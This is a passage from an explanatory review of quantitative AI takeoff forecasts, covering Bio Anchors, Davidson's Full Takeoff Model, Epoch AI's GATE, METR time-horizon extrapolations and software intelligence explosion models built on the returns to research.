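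### From Bio Anchors to the Full Takeoff Model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report turned this reasoning into a forecast. Cotra used biology as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy. For example, a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) in its first 30 years, while evolution used vastly more. The central estimate was around 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra then projected trends in algorithms, chip prices and spending to estimate when a company could afford such a training run.

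Bio Anchors left out the help that AI would give along the way. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added it in what became known as the Full Takeoff Model. The model's central quantity is the effective compute in the largest training run:

C = S × H × D

S is software quality, H is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and D is the number of dollars spent on the run. Because C is the product of the three, its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If each doubled every three years, C would double every year.

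### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson asks how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. AI counts as able to automate a task if companies could profitably switch to using it for that task within a year, whether or not they do. The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but it corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

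The "effective FLOP gap" is how many times more effective compute it takes to train the second kind of AI than the first. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, or four factors of ten, and anything from one factor of ten to eight seemed plausible. Several weak pieces of evidence went into this guess:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five factors of ten.
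- People with 10% bigger brains score about five IQ points higher. A brain ten times as big would then add about 120 points, which seems more than enough to cross the gap. Training an AI model ten times as big might take 100 times the compute, for a gap of two factors of ten.
- If the easiest fifth of tasks needs training on problems that take ten seconds, and the hardest tasks need training on problems that take a month, the gap is more than five factors of ten.

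The brain comparison is the weakest of these because it treats intelligence as a single scale. AI is already far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so it could automate a fifth of the economy's thinking work long before it could do the rest. AI also took decades to go from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and checkers, which is some evidence against a narrow gap. Davidson's possible explanations include that investment in those games grew much more slowly and that AI didn't help with the research.

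### Crossing the gap at constant growth

Davidson expected that once investors recognise what AI is worth, world spending on AI chips will double every three years, FLOP per dollar will double every three years at first, and software efficiency will double every 2.2 years. Together these add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Companies can also use a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run. That share could triple every year until it reached a cap, so its total contribution is fixed, at one order of magnitude in Davidson's example.

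The crossing time is then

T = (G − f) / g

where G is the gap in factors of ten, f is the part that the rising share of chips covers, and g is the yearly growth from everything else. With G = 4, f = 1 and g = 0.4, crossing takes 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to eight. With G = 2 it takes 2.5 years. Halving the number of factors of ten therefore cuts the time by two-thirds, because the rising share of chips covers so much of a small gap.

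### Adding the feedback from automation

The full model drops the assumption of constant growth. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model has three CES functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. At each time step, the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI does those tasks in all three areas, which improves software and chips and makes the economy richer. These gains pay for a bigger training run at the next step. Investment jumps when AI can automate 6% of tasks, a moment Davidson calls "wake up".

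Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks in research. The researchers who used to do them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. If AI only keeps up with them on its own tasks, output doubles. If the company runs a huge number of AI workers, output rises further, until the human tasks hold it back. For an automated share x, the increase lies between

1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

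where ρ is the CES parameter from the first section, here applied to one task replacing another. Davidson's best guess of −0.5, an elasticity of 0.67, makes the second exponent 3, so automating half the tasks multiplies output by between two and eight. These are immediate gains, which shrink as ideas get harder to find.

A hand calculation shows roughly what this does to the crossing time. Let p run from 0 at the start of the gap to 1 at the end, and suppose that tasks fall to AI evenly along the way, so that the share left to people is 0.8 × (1 − p). If progress speeds up by only the smaller of the two amounts, each stretch of the gap takes that same share of the time it would otherwise have taken:

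T = T₀ × ∫₀¹ 0.8 × (1 − p) dp = 0.4 × T₀

By hand calculation, the takeoff lasts 40% as long as it would without AI's help, which agrees with Davidson's simulations, where automation shortened it by a factor of about 2.5. The agreement is partly luck, because the hand calculation ignores both diminishing returns and the extra output from running very large numbers of AI workers, and these omissions affect the estimate in opposite directions.

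### Why the median came out near three years

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Constant growth, gap of 10,000 | 8 |
| Full model without AI's help | 12 |
| Full model with AI's help | 5 |
| Allowing for uncertainty about the gap | 4 |
| Also allowing research to be easier to automate | 3 |

*Stages of Davidson's estimate, for tasks in the whole economy*

The second figure is higher than the first because the full model includes bottlenecks that the simple formula leaves out. Feedback from automation then shortens the 12 years to five.

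The last two steps come from 10,000 simulations that drew each uncertain number at random from a range. Some draws combined a low training requirement with a wide gap, which would mean AI could already do a substantial part of the economy's work. Davidson redrew those cases, and the median gap fell from 10,000 to about 2,000. In many of the remaining simulations, AI research was easier to automate than other work, so AI was already greatly speeding up research by the time it could do 20% of tasks in the economy.

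The final median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of simulations below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The interactive version's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6 years. The report's median for tasks within hardware and software research was 4.3 years, longer than for the economy as a whole, because the transition in research starts earlier, when AI has sped things up less.

Davidson personally kept the three-year median but widened the range to between 0.3 and 20 years, partly because the model leaves out sudden jumps in capability and delays in putting AI to use. The model also leaves out training data, which could become scarce while compute is plentiful.

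### What moved the result most

Davidson varied each input from its cautious value to its aggressive one while holding the others fixed. The compute needed for full automation mattered most, followed by the size of the gap. The duplication penalty in research and the returns to software research came next, and Davidson has since studied those returns in more detail. The fifth was how much easier research is to automate than other work, and the sixth was the strength of the bottleneck from human tasks.

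The two most important inputs therefore have the least evidence behind them. They are also linked, because the gap can't be wider than the distance from today's largest training run to the full requirement. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033 and the median takeoff shrank from 2.9 to 1.7 years.

The seventh item on the list was how far a company can make up for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer. Under Davidson's central assumptions, by the time anyone could train a fully capable AI, the world would have enough compute to run about ten trillion copies of it. Some of that compute could be used to have weaker AI systems try a problem many times and pick the best answer. Davidson thought this might reduce the training requirement by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and including it moved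 the best-guess date about five years earlier.

### Criticisms of the model's structure

A critic who read the model's code found that multiplying the compute estimate for the hardest tasks by 1,000, while leaving the estimate for the easiest 20% unchanged, makes the wake-up arrive about two and a half years earlier. This is odd, because you would expect early automation to arrive on the same date as before.

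This happens because the model calculates all the other thresholds from the size of the gap. For instance, the compute needed to automate 5% of tasks is the full requirement divided by the gap raised to the power 9.5/7. With a full requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of 10⁴, that is about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP. Raising the full requirement to 10³⁹ and the gap to 10⁷ leaves the 20% threshold at 10³² but lowers the 5% threshold to 10²⁹·⁵, so making the hardest tasks harder to automate reduces the compute needed for the easiest ones by a factor of about 12.

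Davidson replied that if tasks bunch together above the 20% mark, they probably also bunch together below it. This is a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the last tasks are special. Many people think this about research. They expect AI to write code long before it can choose a good research question, but that implies little about how hard the easiest tasks are. When the critic rewrote the code so that the early thresholds depended only on the 20% mark, takeoff in this example lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

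The critic also disputed one of the model's best-known findings, that for a fixed training requirement, a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner. Davidson's explanation was that a wider gap means useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to help. This holds when only the gap changes, but whatever makes the last tasks hard for AI might also make them harder to work around. When the critic widened the gap to 10⁷, lowered the elasticity from 0.67 to 0.44 and removed the option of letting AI think for longer, full automation came later. The finding therefore depends on the other inputs staying fixed, and Davidson's report didn't show that they would.

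Another problem is that automation may create new tasks that AI can't yet do. Davidson suggested allowing for this by assuming a stronger bottleneck and counting the new tasks in the training requirement. The critic answered that the requirement would then change over time, so a user would have to forecast much of the future before running the model. These criticisms make it risky to draw general lessons by changing one setting at a time, though none of them shows that takeoff will be slow.

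### GATE and the decision to invest

Erdil and colleagues built GATE, a model that calculates how quickly investment grows, which Davidson had to guess. Every year, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Buying chips faster costs more per chip, and chips wear out at 30% a year.

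Automation still depends on training compute. With the default settings, full automation takes 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP, a figure from Bio Anchors. Automating all tasks takes nearly a million times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them, compared with 10,000 times in Davidson's model. As in that model, more inference compute can make up for a smaller training run. Multiplying inference compute by 100 has the same effect as multiplying training compute by ten, up to a limit of about 300 times.

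The elasticity between tasks is 0.61, slightly lower than Davidson's 0.67. This small difference matters more as automation advances.

| Share of tasks automated | AI only keeps pace with people | Unlimited AI, elasticity 0.67 | Unlimited AI, elasticity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 5.8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 | 34 |

*Output of all tasks relative to the start, if people move freely to the remaining tasks*

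Erdil and colleagues based the 0.61 on studies of how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy, which found elasticities between 0.45 and 0.87. They need a measure of how easily one task can make up for another, which is not quite the same. There may be no better data, but the estimate is less reliable than its two decimal places suggest.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's post announcing the model, reported that investment in compute might exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Even with cautious assumptions, the world could build up enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During that period the economy would grow at two to 20 times its usual 3% a year. Epoch AI warned against reading these results as precise forecasts.

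*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the model's default run has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025 and the economy growing by 23% in 2027. It calls the growth figure extremely unlikely. The investment figure is more than 100 times the roughly $200 billion actually spent on AI compute in 2024.

When Potlogea and Ho assumed that companies capture only a tenth of the benefit of their research and that investors doubt full automation is possible, first-year investment in GATE fell from 24% of world output to 15%. If displaced workers also can't change jobs, the modeled economy still grows by 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho concluded that the world may be investing too little in AI, but an error in the model is at least as likely, because GATE misses an observed quantity by a factor of 100 and its builders can't explain why.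 Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* still listed calibrating GATE against real-world data as further work.

A more basic limitation of GATE as a model of research automation is that its AI workers don't do any software research. Software progress depends on how much money the planner spends on that research, and AI workers speed up progress only by making the world rich enough to spend more. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense. GATE is therefore more useful for thinking about how much compute the world might pay for than about how quickly a company could improve its AI by using AI researchers.

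### The 2023 inputs in hindsight

Davidson's dates reflect what seemed reasonable in 2023, but several of the inputs behind them have since proved too low.

| Input | Davidson's figure in 2023 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by early 2025 |
| Software progress per year | 1.3-fold | about 3-fold |
| Growth of world computing capacity per year | 1.6-fold after wake-up | 2.6-fold by November 2026 |

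Davidson's figure for software was deliberately cautious. He noted that most measurements showed algorithms doubling in quality every one to two years, but assumed slower progress for AI that could do everything. Erdil and colleagues start GATE with software doubling about once a year, and cite a later estimate that software for language models doubles about every eight months, or improves nearly threefold a year.

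These differences have a large effect on the crossing time. By the first section's estimate, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year. At 12-fold, the largest training run would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 3.7 years without any help from AI. Davidson got below eight years only by including feedback from automation. Training runs can't keep growing faster than the supply of chips forever, but even if they grew only as fast as world computing capacity, with software efficiency still tripling every year, the crossing would take 4.5 years.

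The date of full automation moves even more. If software efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, the largest run of early 2025 was equivalent to at least 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 software. If effective compute then grew 12-fold a year, it would reach Davidson's 20% mark of 10³² in 2029 and the full requirement of 10³⁶ in 2033, ten years before the 2023 median. This calculation keeps Davidson's training requirement and changes only how fast the inputs grow.

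The requirement and the gap remain as uncertain as they were in 2023. Davidson doubted that a system trained with 10²⁷ effective FLOP could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, and companies have now passed that level of compute. For AI research, the closest evidence is that AI now writes most of Anthropic's approved code, but writing code is only part of research, and nobody has measured how much of the rest AI could do.

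## Effective compute as a stand-in for agent ability

Compute-driven models use an assumption in place of this missing measurement: the share of tasks that AI can do is a fixed function of effective compute. Under this assumption, two systems with the same effective compute can do the same share of tasks, however their developers built them. A forecaster who accepts this needs no separate variable for autonomy.

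Effective compute can stand in for agent ability partly because it includes better algorithms. For example, a training method that helps agents recover from their mistakes is equivalent to some number of extra FLOP, but modelers have to estimate how many.

### From compute to a share of tasks

*GATE* draws a straight line between two thresholds on a logarithmic scale:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

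The share of tasks that AI can do stays at a starting level until effective compute passes a lower threshold, then rises to 100% at an upper threshold. With Davidson's thresholds of 10³² FLOP for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ FLOP for all of them, each tenfold increase in effective compute between them adds 20 percentage points, so 10³⁴ FLOP gives 60%.

Nobody has measured f₀, the starting point of the line. Erdil and colleagues choose the value that makes the model's spending on compute match the share of world output that people actually spend on it. The value is therefore based on spending rather than on any test of what AI can do.

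METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses an S-shaped curve instead:

f = 1 / (1 + (C₅₀/C)^v)

C₅₀ is the effective compute that automates half of AI research, and v determines how quickly the automated share rises as effective compute grows. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it. METR put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, based largely on educated guesses. By hand calculation, that range means going from 50% to 99% automation takes between 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows steadily at 12-fold a year, this takes between 2.8 and 7.8 years. On *GATE*'s line with Davidson's thresholds, the same step takes only 280 times as much compute, or 2.3 years.

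METR says the two main uncertainties in forecasting dates are how effective compute relates to automation and how to measure algorithmic progress. It left time horizons out of its model because, in a more complex model from the AI Futures Project, changing one assumption about the shape of the horizon curve could move the forecast date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

### From compute to a time horizon

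A forecaster who wants to keep autonomy visible can map effective compute to the time horizon. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a power law:

Y = k × (A × C)^γ

Y is the 50% horizon, C is now training compute alone, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and k sets the units. The estimate of γ is 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much.

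Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give a reason to expect a power law. Suppose a task has n steps, and at each one the agent has the same small chance ε of ruining the whole task. The longest task it completes at success rate q then has about

n = −ln(q) / ε

steps. An agent that goes wrong once in 100 steps has a 50% horizon of 69 steps, and halving its error rate doubles the horizon. Error rates tend to fall as a power of compute, so horizons should rise as one.

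This explanation is a little too simple. It implies that 80% horizons are about a third as long as 50% horizons, but METR found that they were about a fifth as long. The steps in real tasks also vary in difficulty.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* connects the two forms of the mapping through the time people take to complete METR's tasks. Its central estimate is that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the research work people still did, with a range of roughly 30% to 73%. The estimate comes from just 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours, so it is weak evidence about projects that last for months.

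The choice between a share and a horizon affects how long extra compute seems worth having. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two programmers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in between. The agent's success rate can't exceed 100%, so better models eventually make little difference to this programmer. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks, and benefits from every improvement. AI research would resemble the first case if agents could split any project into week-long pieces, and the second if they couldn't.

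### How much of the growth came from compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested the power law on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families with several sizes each. Within a family the training methods barely change, so differences in horizon should mostly reflect compute. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark. This rose to 95% after they adjusted for Llama's developers having trained every size on the same body of text.

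This pattern is regular over about four orders of magnitude of compute, and it is the best evidence for the proxy. But most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. The Llama horizons were measured on METR's own tasks, but with less care than METR usually takes. The curve also flattened somewhat for the largest models.

The slope gives a way to divide up past growth. Dividing the growth rate of horizons by γ gives the growth rate of effective compute. Subtracting the growth of training compute leaves the contribution of algorithms, which comes to about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* turns this into a share, using training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year:

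ln 3.5 / (ln 3.5 + ln 4.5) = 46%

The interval runs from 31% to 71%. Two other methods gave 52% and 40%, so an even split between training compute and algorithms is a fair summary. However, "algorithms" here means everything that training compute doesn't explain, including better scaffolding and longer reasoning.

### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker expect that halving the growth of compute would slow horizon growth by 50%, because a shortage of experiment compute would slow algorithmic progress too. The slowdown would be only 27% if the 46% of horizon growth that comes from algorithms were unaffected.

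They applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts from 2025, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years, because more of the progress would come after the slowdown. When they allowed for the flattening among large models, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% success grew from two years to seven.

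These dates already look too late. METR's November 2026 update put the best agents' time horizon at about one work week. One work-month is two doublings away. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, agents would reach it in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

The speed of recent progress is also hard to reconcile with the power law. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year. With γ at 0.454, that would require effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year. If training compute still grows 4.5-fold, algorithmic progress would have to contribute the remaining factor of 36, which is at the top of the interval and well above any estimate in the first section. Either software progress has become extraordinarily fast, or horizons are growing partly for reasons that the slope from Llama and Qwen doesn't capture.

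### Longer horizons from similar training compute

Reinforcement learning is the most likely way for agents' time horizons to jump while training compute barely rises. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and whatever led to success is strengthened. Suppose it accounts for 1% of a model's training compute. A company could then multiply it by 20, which might make agents much better, while raising total training compute by only 19%. This can't go on for long, because once reinforcement learning makes up half the total, another 20-fold increase makes the whole training run more than ten times as large.

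Reinforcement learning also improves some abilities much more than others. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson lists features that make a task easier for AI, such as plentiful training data and answers that are easier to check than to produce. Two companies could use the same effective compute to train agents on different kinds of tasks, and those agents could end up able to do different shares of AI research.

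Letting a model reason for longer at run time can have a similar effect. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Both Davidson's model and *GATE* include a limited version of this trade-off between run-time and training compute. Fogelson and colleagues report that time horizons have so far shown sharply diminishing returns to extra run-time compute, which suggests a limit is reasonable. They leave a formula that combines training and run-time compute to future work.

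There is less evidence on scaffolding. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a survey of 18 researchers at Anthropic about its model Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding, with no new training run. These are opinions, and Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with the researchers. Still, some of the people closest to the model thought that its effective training compute didn't fully determine what it could do.

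### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

If these methods matter, progress should have sped up when companies adopted them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for such a speed-up in four metrics. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the data available at a given date and checked how well each predicted the next six months. They then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

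Three metrics had accelerated: METR's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of maths benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many kinds of benchmarks. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. Epoch AI also couldn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and run-time compute, because companies began using more of both within the same few months.

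Acceleration alone is consistent with using effective compute as a proxy for agent ability, because reasoning models could be an algorithmic advance that made effective compute grow faster. The fourth metric is harder to explain this way, because scores on WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, didn't accelerate. A single scale can fit all four metrics only if WeirdML happened to become harder to improve on just as reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI suggests a more natural explanation, that companies hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

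The metrics that accelerated depend heavily on coding and maths, and companies can train models for these more easily than for research judgement. A forecaster who infers effective compute from coding scores could therefore overestimate how much AI research a system can do.

Individual releases are harder to interpret. Todd reports that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's capability index, and estimates its 50% horizon at around 40 hours, compared with about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. The jump could reflect a better way to train agents, or it could reflect greater effective compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. Training a model that size on proportionally more text takes 25 times the compute, for which the power law predicts a horizon of about 52 hours. If price is a fair guide to size,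 greater effective compute could therefore account for the whole jump.

### Two models with equal effective compute

Suppose two models have the same effective compute, calculated from training compute and the usual estimates of software progress. Model A has a horizon of 10 hours. Model B, which has had more reinforcement learning and has better scaffolding, has a horizon of 40 hours. A forecaster who sees only effective compute would give both models a 10-hour horizon.

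With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improving 3.5-fold, the power law makes horizons grow 3.5-fold a year. The error in the forecast date is then

ln(40/10) / ln(3.5) = 1.1 years

This error is the same for every milestone, as long as Model B's advantage is a single jump. If its methods also double the growth rate, as Epoch AI's results suggest they might, the error gets larger for more distant milestones.

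| Horizon needed | Forecast from Model A | Model B, same growth | Model B, double growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 work-year | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 work-years | 6.0 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

*Years until agents reach each horizon*

Effective compute can still stand in for agent ability if the forecaster infers it from what agents can do. Model B would then have 21 times as much effective compute, because that increase corresponds to a fourfold longer horizon when γ is 0.454. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) does something similar by extrapolating METR's horizons to find how much effective compute automated coding needs. But the forecast then depends on the horizon data and loses the main advantage of the compute-driven approach, which is that its inputs are easy to measure.

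An error of a year or so can produce a much larger error in the speedup. If people still have to do 30% of research tasks with Model A, the central estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* implies that a horizon four times as long would cut that share to about 5%. In METR's simple model, people can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, so research labour rises to 3.3 times its original level with Model A and 20 times with Model B. At the cautious end of the range, people would still do 15% of the tasks with Model B, and research labour would rise to about seven times its original level.

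## Growth models in which the difficulty of new ideas decides

Once AI can do every research task, a longer time horizon adds nothing, because people have no tasks left to hand over. If the company's stock of chips is also fixed, progress speeds up when better software adds AI researchers faster than new ideas get harder to find, and fades otherwise. One family of models consists of little more than this comparison.

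The case for treating ideas as the binding constraint is strongest under full automation. Other fields have had to tackle harder and harder problems with a workforce that grows slowly. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even today's efficiency improvements would expand an AI company's research workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Chip design has long had a similar feedback loop, since better chips run better design tools, but people still did much of the work. With no people needed and labour this plentiful, the difficulty of finding the next idea would determine the rate of progress.

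### The condition for acceleration

The idea production function gives the growth rate of software quality:

Ȧ/A = θ × F^λ / A^(1−φ)

After full automation on fixed chips, research effort is proportional to software quality, so F = kA. Substituting this gives

Ȧ/A = c × A^(λ − (1 − φ))

where c is a constant. The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is larger than 1 − φ, which is the same as saying that r, or λ/(1 − φ), is above 1. Eth and Davidson build their argument on this condition. If r is exactly 1, software keeps improving at the same exponential rate. If r is below 1, software still improves, but more and more slowly.

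Setting F = kA is easy to justify if better software only makes AI cheaper to run, because halving the cost doubles the number of AI researchers. It is harder if better software makes each researcher more capable, because the modeller then has to decide how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues call the usual assumption "potentially questionable". It could be too cautious, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

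The condition is more intuitive as a comparison of costs. Because r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles once, each software doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. By then the company has twice as many AI researchers, so the time needed, relative to the previous doubling, is

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 2, the next doubling requires 1.41 times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers work on it, so it takes 0.71 times as long. At r = 1.2, it requires 1.78 times as much research and takes 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.83, it requires 2.31 times as much research, which is more than the doubled workforce can offset, so it takes 1.15 times as long.

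| r | Each doubling, relative to the last | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.15 | 20.6 | 106 | never finish |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | never finish |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

*Total time, where the first doubling takes one unit*

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as good, and 20 make it about a million times as good. If the first doubling takes a month, 20 doublings take a little over eight months at r = 1.2 and almost nine years at r = 0.83. The last column is a mathematical artefact, since software can't become infinitely good, but it shows why people call growth an "explosion" when r is above 1.

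The difference would be hard to see at first, because the first three doublings take 2.7 months at r = 1.2 and 3.5 months at r = 0.83, and errors in measuring software progress could easily hide a gap that small. A company might be well into an explosion or a slowdown before its staff could tell which it was.

### How fast, as well as whether

The formula above leaves out the duplication penalty by setting λ to 1. The general version is

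2^(λ × (1/r − 1))

so two models with the same r can disagree badly about speed. Chan and colleagues average the results for three fields from Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which gives λ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01, for an r of about 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that nine doublings take 17 months.

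A λ of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, when the duplication penalty is supposed to make progress less than double. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a middle value of 0.3 for the same exponent. They multiply a duplication penalty of 0.6 by a half because they give experiment compute, which they hold fixed, half the weight in research. With an r of 1.39 and an exponent of 0.3, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last, and progress needs about 40 doublings to become ten times as fast. With the same r and an exponent of 1.40, it needs 8.5. The published argument is mostly about r, and the exponent has been studied much less.

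### A simulation with a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company gets AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, all thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. They run the simulation many times, each time with random values for four uncertain quantities.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
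| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on research labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden estimate an eightfold speed-up from 900 times the labour, although their own formula gives about 15, from a factor of 5.5 for faster thinking and 2.8 for more workers. Five AI researchers surveyed gave answers that imply 10 or 28, depending on how the interviewer put the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easier improvements.

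The ceiling is the best software that could ever exist for a given amount of compute. Each time software doubles, r falls by the same amount, reaching zero at the ceiling. In 57% of simulations, at least three years of AI progress (about the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT) happen within one year. In 18%, at least ten years do. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the *AI 2027* scenario fits about ten years of progress into 13 months, and their model gives roughly a 20% chance of faster progress than that.

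Running the model by hand with the four middle values shows where these results come from. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, up from a previous rate of four times a year. That equals 6.5 years of software progress at the earlier rate, or just over three years of AI progress, because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software. But r falls below 1 after about eight doublings, in less than three months. At its peak, progress is only about 16% faster than on the first day.

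The middle case produces 3.2 years of progress in the first year, but progress that stayed eight times as fast all year would have produced four. The slowdown near the ceiling therefore more than cancels the gain from the feedback loop, and nearly all of the explosion comes from the initial speed-up. Starting with an r of 0.8 instead of 1.2 reduces the year's progress from 3.2 years to 1.9, while halving the initial speed-up reduces it to 2.2. The threshold at r = 1 therefore matters less over one year than the theory suggests. It matters far more for the extreme outcomes, because fitting ten years of progress into one requires r to stay above 1 for a long time and the ceiling to be far away.

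Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which faster progress forces the company to shorten its training runs, and the results hardly changed. In another version, where AI's contribution grows gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. However, they had also raised r and increased the distance to the ceiling because this version starts earlier.

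### How far away the ceiling is

The ceiling is the least certain of the four quantities. To illustrate, Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train. A human brain uses about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years, so AI could become 10,000 times more efficient before it learned as efficiently as people do. They allow for a gain of anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 times.

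They then add another four to ten factors of ten for ways software could beat the brain. The largest possible gain is based on the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, under which a language model should be trained on about 20 word fragments for each of its parameters (adjustable numbers). A brain has around 10¹⁴ connections but takes in perhaps 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. By the Chinchilla standard, the brain is far too large for so little data, and a better balance could save a factor of 10 to 100,000.

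James Tillman, a researcher at Davidson's organisation, Forethought, doubts this argument. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) notes that taking it literally leads to the odd result that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. The scaling laws come from language models, and nobody knows whether they apply to anything like a brain.

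The true range could also be wider at the top. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson accepted that the uncertainty is much larger than the simulation allows, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He got the numbers by interviewing people about possible gains beyond the brain and asking others to review their guesses.

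### Where estimates of r come from

To estimate r for a field, researchers divide the growth rate of its software efficiency by the growth rate of the research that went into it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys methods for estimating r and warns that practical difficulties can make the results highly uncertain or unreliable.

Epoch AI estimated an r of about 0.8 for computer chess, based on how efficiently programs run. At that value, a chess program that improved itself would make slower and slower progress. For computer vision, the estimate was 1.4, based on how many times training efficiency doubled each time the number of researchers doubled. Estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 1.1 to 3.5. Davidson and Houlden consider the vision data the best available and the most relevant.

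Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one field's data come close to ruling out a slowdown.

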